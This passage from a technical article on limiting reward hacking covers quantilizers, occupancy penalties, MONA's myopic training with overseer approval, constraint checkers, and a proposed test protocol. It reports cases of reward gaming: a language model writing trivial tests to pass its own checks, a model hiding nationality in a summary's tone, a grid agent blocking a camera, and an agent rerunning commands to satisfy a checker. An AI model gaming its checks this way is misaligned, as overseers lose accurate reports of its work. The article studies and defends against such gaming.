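where *R̂ᵢ* is its predicted score and σ is the typical spread of scores. With β = 0 the choice is random, and with a very large β it is ordinary best-of-*n*. With 75 candidates and a simulated arm that responded too weakly, Khattar and colleagues found that β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and lowered violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent. No single β was best for every type of error, and the researchers call the benefit modest.

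Another variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random for each choice. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, this approximates the distribution that is optimal under a KL penalty. By the same argument as before, its density ratio is at most the average number of candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes pessimistic selection, using a technique that detects unfamiliar inputs. It proves that this improves on best-of-*n*, but only in a simplified model that is not meant to be realistic.

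### Penalizing unusual states

Sampling limits individual choices, but many choices together can still lead to harm. An occupancy penalty discourages the learner from spending time in states that the base policy rarely visits. Kosoy's exact method requires the transition probabilities, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues use recorded behavior.

They first update the network that estimates the log density ratio, *d*(*s*, *a*). The learner then trains for a while on the adjusted reward

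$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,e^{d(s,a)},$$

and the cycle repeats. The charge is proportional to the density ratio, so a state and action that the learner visits 100 times as often as the base policy does costs 100 times as much as one that both visit equally often. The theory suggests setting λ to σ√(1 − *r*²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy and *r* is its correlation with the true reward. If *r* is 0.8, λ is 0.6σ. To estimate *r*, the designer has to measure the true reward on at least some of the base policy's behavior. For a plan step, the designer would record the operator carrying out that step and apply the penalty while training the option.

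The inequality behind their guarantee also gives a bound on unknown cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_D[c] + \text{SD}_D(c)\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

SD is the standard deviation, which is about 3.2 for the operator at the door. The 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9, which gives a bound of 9.7, although its actual average harm is 1.99. The maximizer has a divergence of 999, which gives a bound of about 100, almost exactly its actual average harm. Unlike the quantilizer's own bound, which requires only the average harm under the base policy, this one also requires the standard deviation, which is hard to estimate when serious harm is rare.

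Laidlaw's group tested four environments besides the insulin simulator. The table gives the true reward for the best penalty of each kind (higher is better). Traffic figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
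| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomato watering | Rewards standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | Uses a smaller reward model in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as on actions | Not tested |

Without a penalty, the self-driving cars in the traffic simulator blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left the cars on the ramps standing still. The occupancy penalty prevented such disasters in every environment, but its further benefit varied. In the pandemic simulator, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Some failures also don't show up in the medians. In the traffic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone had a median of −1.34, but its standard deviation over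 five runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

In their experiments, chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths than the alternatives. This matters because a designer who can't measure the true reward can't tune the strength precisely.

Laidlaw and colleagues use an example to explain why penalties on actions can fail. The base policy has a tiny probability of moving from a good state to a bad one, where it then stays. The learner doubles that probability. Its actions hardly differ from the base policy's, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two-thirds.

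A penalty can also prevent good changes. The same researchers construct cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but their guarantee never certifies any improvement. Constraining a model to stay close to its base policy also preserves that policy's bad behavior along with the good. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment with the ordinary KL penalty in which training with very little penalty was already making exploits rarer. A stronger penalty pulled the model back toward its original mix of answers, which undid this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

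The designer will notice if the penalty is too strong, because the learner just imitates the base policy, but may mistake a penalty that is too weak for success, because the proxy reward rises. Some recent training runs for language models omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so designers can't assume there is one.

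### Short horizons and an overseer's approval

Training each option only on its own step removes the reward for setting up later exploits, but also the reward for useful preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, suggest a way to get useful preparation back. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

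where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action will help later on. The overseer must judge without seeing what actually happens afterwards. The agent can then learn long-term strategies, but only those that make sense to the overseer in advance.

In plan-based learning, the values Dietterich assigned to his two doors, −2 and −6, are an early form of such approval. A planner could supply similar values by counting the steps in the shortest remaining plan. This count would come from the domain model rather than from observed returns, and it would leave out any harm the model doesn't represent.

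Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. They also compare the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass, so it scored high on its own tests and low on hidden ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. In all ten runs of each method, the researchers began by instructing the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affected how the model explored.

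In the second setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinary learner wrote about the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others, then used the tone to decide. The MONA learner did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

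In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice, whereas with MONA it pushed in a single box, as intended. The researchers also tested intermediate horizons and found that longer ones made the exploit more likely but also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's estimates were noisy.

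Approval has to be a prediction rather than a measure of observed outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The learner soon began to hide nationality in the tone again, because this led the frozen model to better decisions. A system like PEORL, which feeds learned returns back to its planner, would have the same problem if it used those returns as approval.

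The follow-up work so far is small. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rebuilt the grid experiment and replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one. In the original team's released data, agents given ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes, and agents trained using MONA with a perfect overseer never did. Heath also observed no exploits with a trained overseer, but his best agent did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes, compared with 99.9 percent for the original MONA agent. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. An agent that can barely do the task has had little chance to discover the exploit, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that trained overseers are safe.

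MONA limits planning across steps but does not prevent exploits within a single step. At the door, the alarm saves time immediately, so an option trained with MONA would still use it unless the overseer disapproved. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar exploit in their programming task, where the model could hard-code the expected outputs. They recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In their method, a step ends whenever the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to. One plan step, such as "open the door", may contain hundreds of MONA steps, so a designer who shortens the horizon to one plan step does not restrict any of the planning within it.

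The method also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players. For this reason, the researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems. When MONA fails, the overseer's approval stays high while the later steps go worse than the overseer predicted. A designer should log both the approval and the results of the later steps, but keep those results out of the training reward.

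### Stating what must not change

The designer can also add prohibitions to each step, such as "the alarm stays silent" or "the robot touches nobody", and check them throughout execution. Banning the alarm has the same effect as disconnecting it, so the maximizer settles on repeated requests. Its total of 13 is better than any in the table of door-opening rules, because the designer has used knowledge that a quantilizer doesn't need.

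This protects only against hazards on the list. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints shift the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. Farquhar and colleagues think it is sensible to let an agent act freely within safe limits, for example when it manages a data center. But they think this works mainly where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about each outcome.

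It also matters whether a violation is forbidden or only lowers the score. Khattar and colleagues found that their system chose unsafe movements for two reasons. Sometimes the simulator predicted the violation, but progress on the task outweighed the penalty. A strict rule prevents this by discarding every candidate with a predicted violation. At other times, the simulator failed to predict the violation, so no rule based on its predictions could help.

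The unpredicted violations became more common as the number of candidates grew. When the researchers applied the strict rule to the same set of recorded decisions, with errors in the predicted positions, it selected an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. More candidates meant more chances to find one that scored well and looked safe but wasn't. A designer should therefore compare the number of violations the checker reports with the number an independent observer finds. If the checker's count stays at zero while the observer's grows, the learner is exploiting the checker.

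Language-model agents have a similar problem when another model checks whether they followed a procedure. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a rule that rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code, but the agent could satisfy the checker by running the same test command several times. The paper adds simple symbolic checks on each action for patterns such as consecutive repetition or commands that do nothing. The agent loses one point for a violation and gains nothing for compliance, so it can't collect reward by complying over and over. According to the paper, these checks largely prevent the most common exploits, though they too cover only patterns that somebody has thought of.

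### A test for plan-restricted learners

A limited search found no published experiment that compares plan restriction with quantilization or with a base-policy constraint, for robots or for language-model agents. The closest studies each cover part of the question. Laidlaw and colleagues compare different base-policy penalties without a planner, and Khattar and colleagues vary how strongly they select from a fixed policy. Ye and colleagues compare learners with and without a plan, but they reward learners for following the plan instead of restricting them to it.

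The following test is a proposal made here, not an established protocol. It requires a simulator that can measure the true reward, a recorded base policy for each step, and a set of options that stays the same throughout. The designer trains four kinds of learner:

| | Options trained to maximize | Options limited by a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Any option at any time** | Neither limit | Step limit only |
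| **Only options that a plan permits** | Plan only | Both limits |

The designer then varies μ, which controls how much longer a permitted plan may be than the shortest plan, for example from 1 to 2. For the quantilizer, *q* can range from 1 (pure imitation) down to 0.01, and best-of-*n* with *n* = 1/*q* approximates it. For every trip, the designer should log the proxy reward, the true reward, the base probability of each chosen execution, and the number of replans.

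The simulator should contain hazards that neither the reward nor the domain model covers, and someone other than the model's designer should add them. Otherwise the test measures only whether a planner can avoid hazards the designer already knew about.

The designer should compare the learners at equal proxy reward as well as after equal training. A plan speeds up learning, so after the same number of trips the plan-restricted learner may have optimized further. It could then look more harmful only because the unrestricted learner hasn't found the exploit yet. For the same reason, the designer should continue training well past the point where the proxy reward levels off.

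| Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| With the plan only, the true reward rises with the proxy to the end of training at every μ, and the chosen executions stay common under the base policy. Adding the step limit brings no improvement. | The plan alone is enough for this task. |
| With the plan only, the proxy rises, the true reward falls, and the chosen executions become rare. Adding the step limit reverses this. | The plan alone is not enough, because the learner is exploiting the freedom inside the steps. |
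| With the plan only, the true reward stays high, but the chosen executions become rare. | The plan isn't limiting optimization. The hazards in this test just happened not to lie where optimization led. |
| With both limits, the true reward falls only when μ is large. | The main problem is the choice between plans, so the designer should lower μ. |
| With both limits, the true reward falls as trips get longer, even at a moderate *q*. | Harm is building up across steps, so the limit should apply to whole trips. |
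| The number of replans keeps rising. | The sanctioned set is growing, and results for the original plan may no longer apply. |

Suppose the door example has one permitted plan and one door. The plan-only learner would get a proxy reward of −5 and a true reward of −105, and every execution it chose would have a base probability of 0.001. A learner with a 0.1-quantilizer inside the step would get a proxy reward of −11.9 and a true reward of −13.9, and 99 percent of its chosen executions would have a base probability of 0.099. The table's second row shows this pattern.

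Measuring rare hazards takes many trips. The 0.1-quantilizer sounds the alarm once in 100 doors, so most short tests would either miss it or overrepresent it. The designer would need about 9,300 doors to estimate the average cost of 1.99 to within 0.2 with 95 percent confidence. Base probabilities take far fewer trips to measure, because every execution provides one. For a language-model agent, the original model can serve as the base policy, and the designer can calculate the base probability of any transcript by multiplying the probabilities this model gives to each piece of text the agent wrote. For a robot, the designer has to estimate these probabilities from recordings, and an execution that appears in none of them should count as a warning even if the trip went well.
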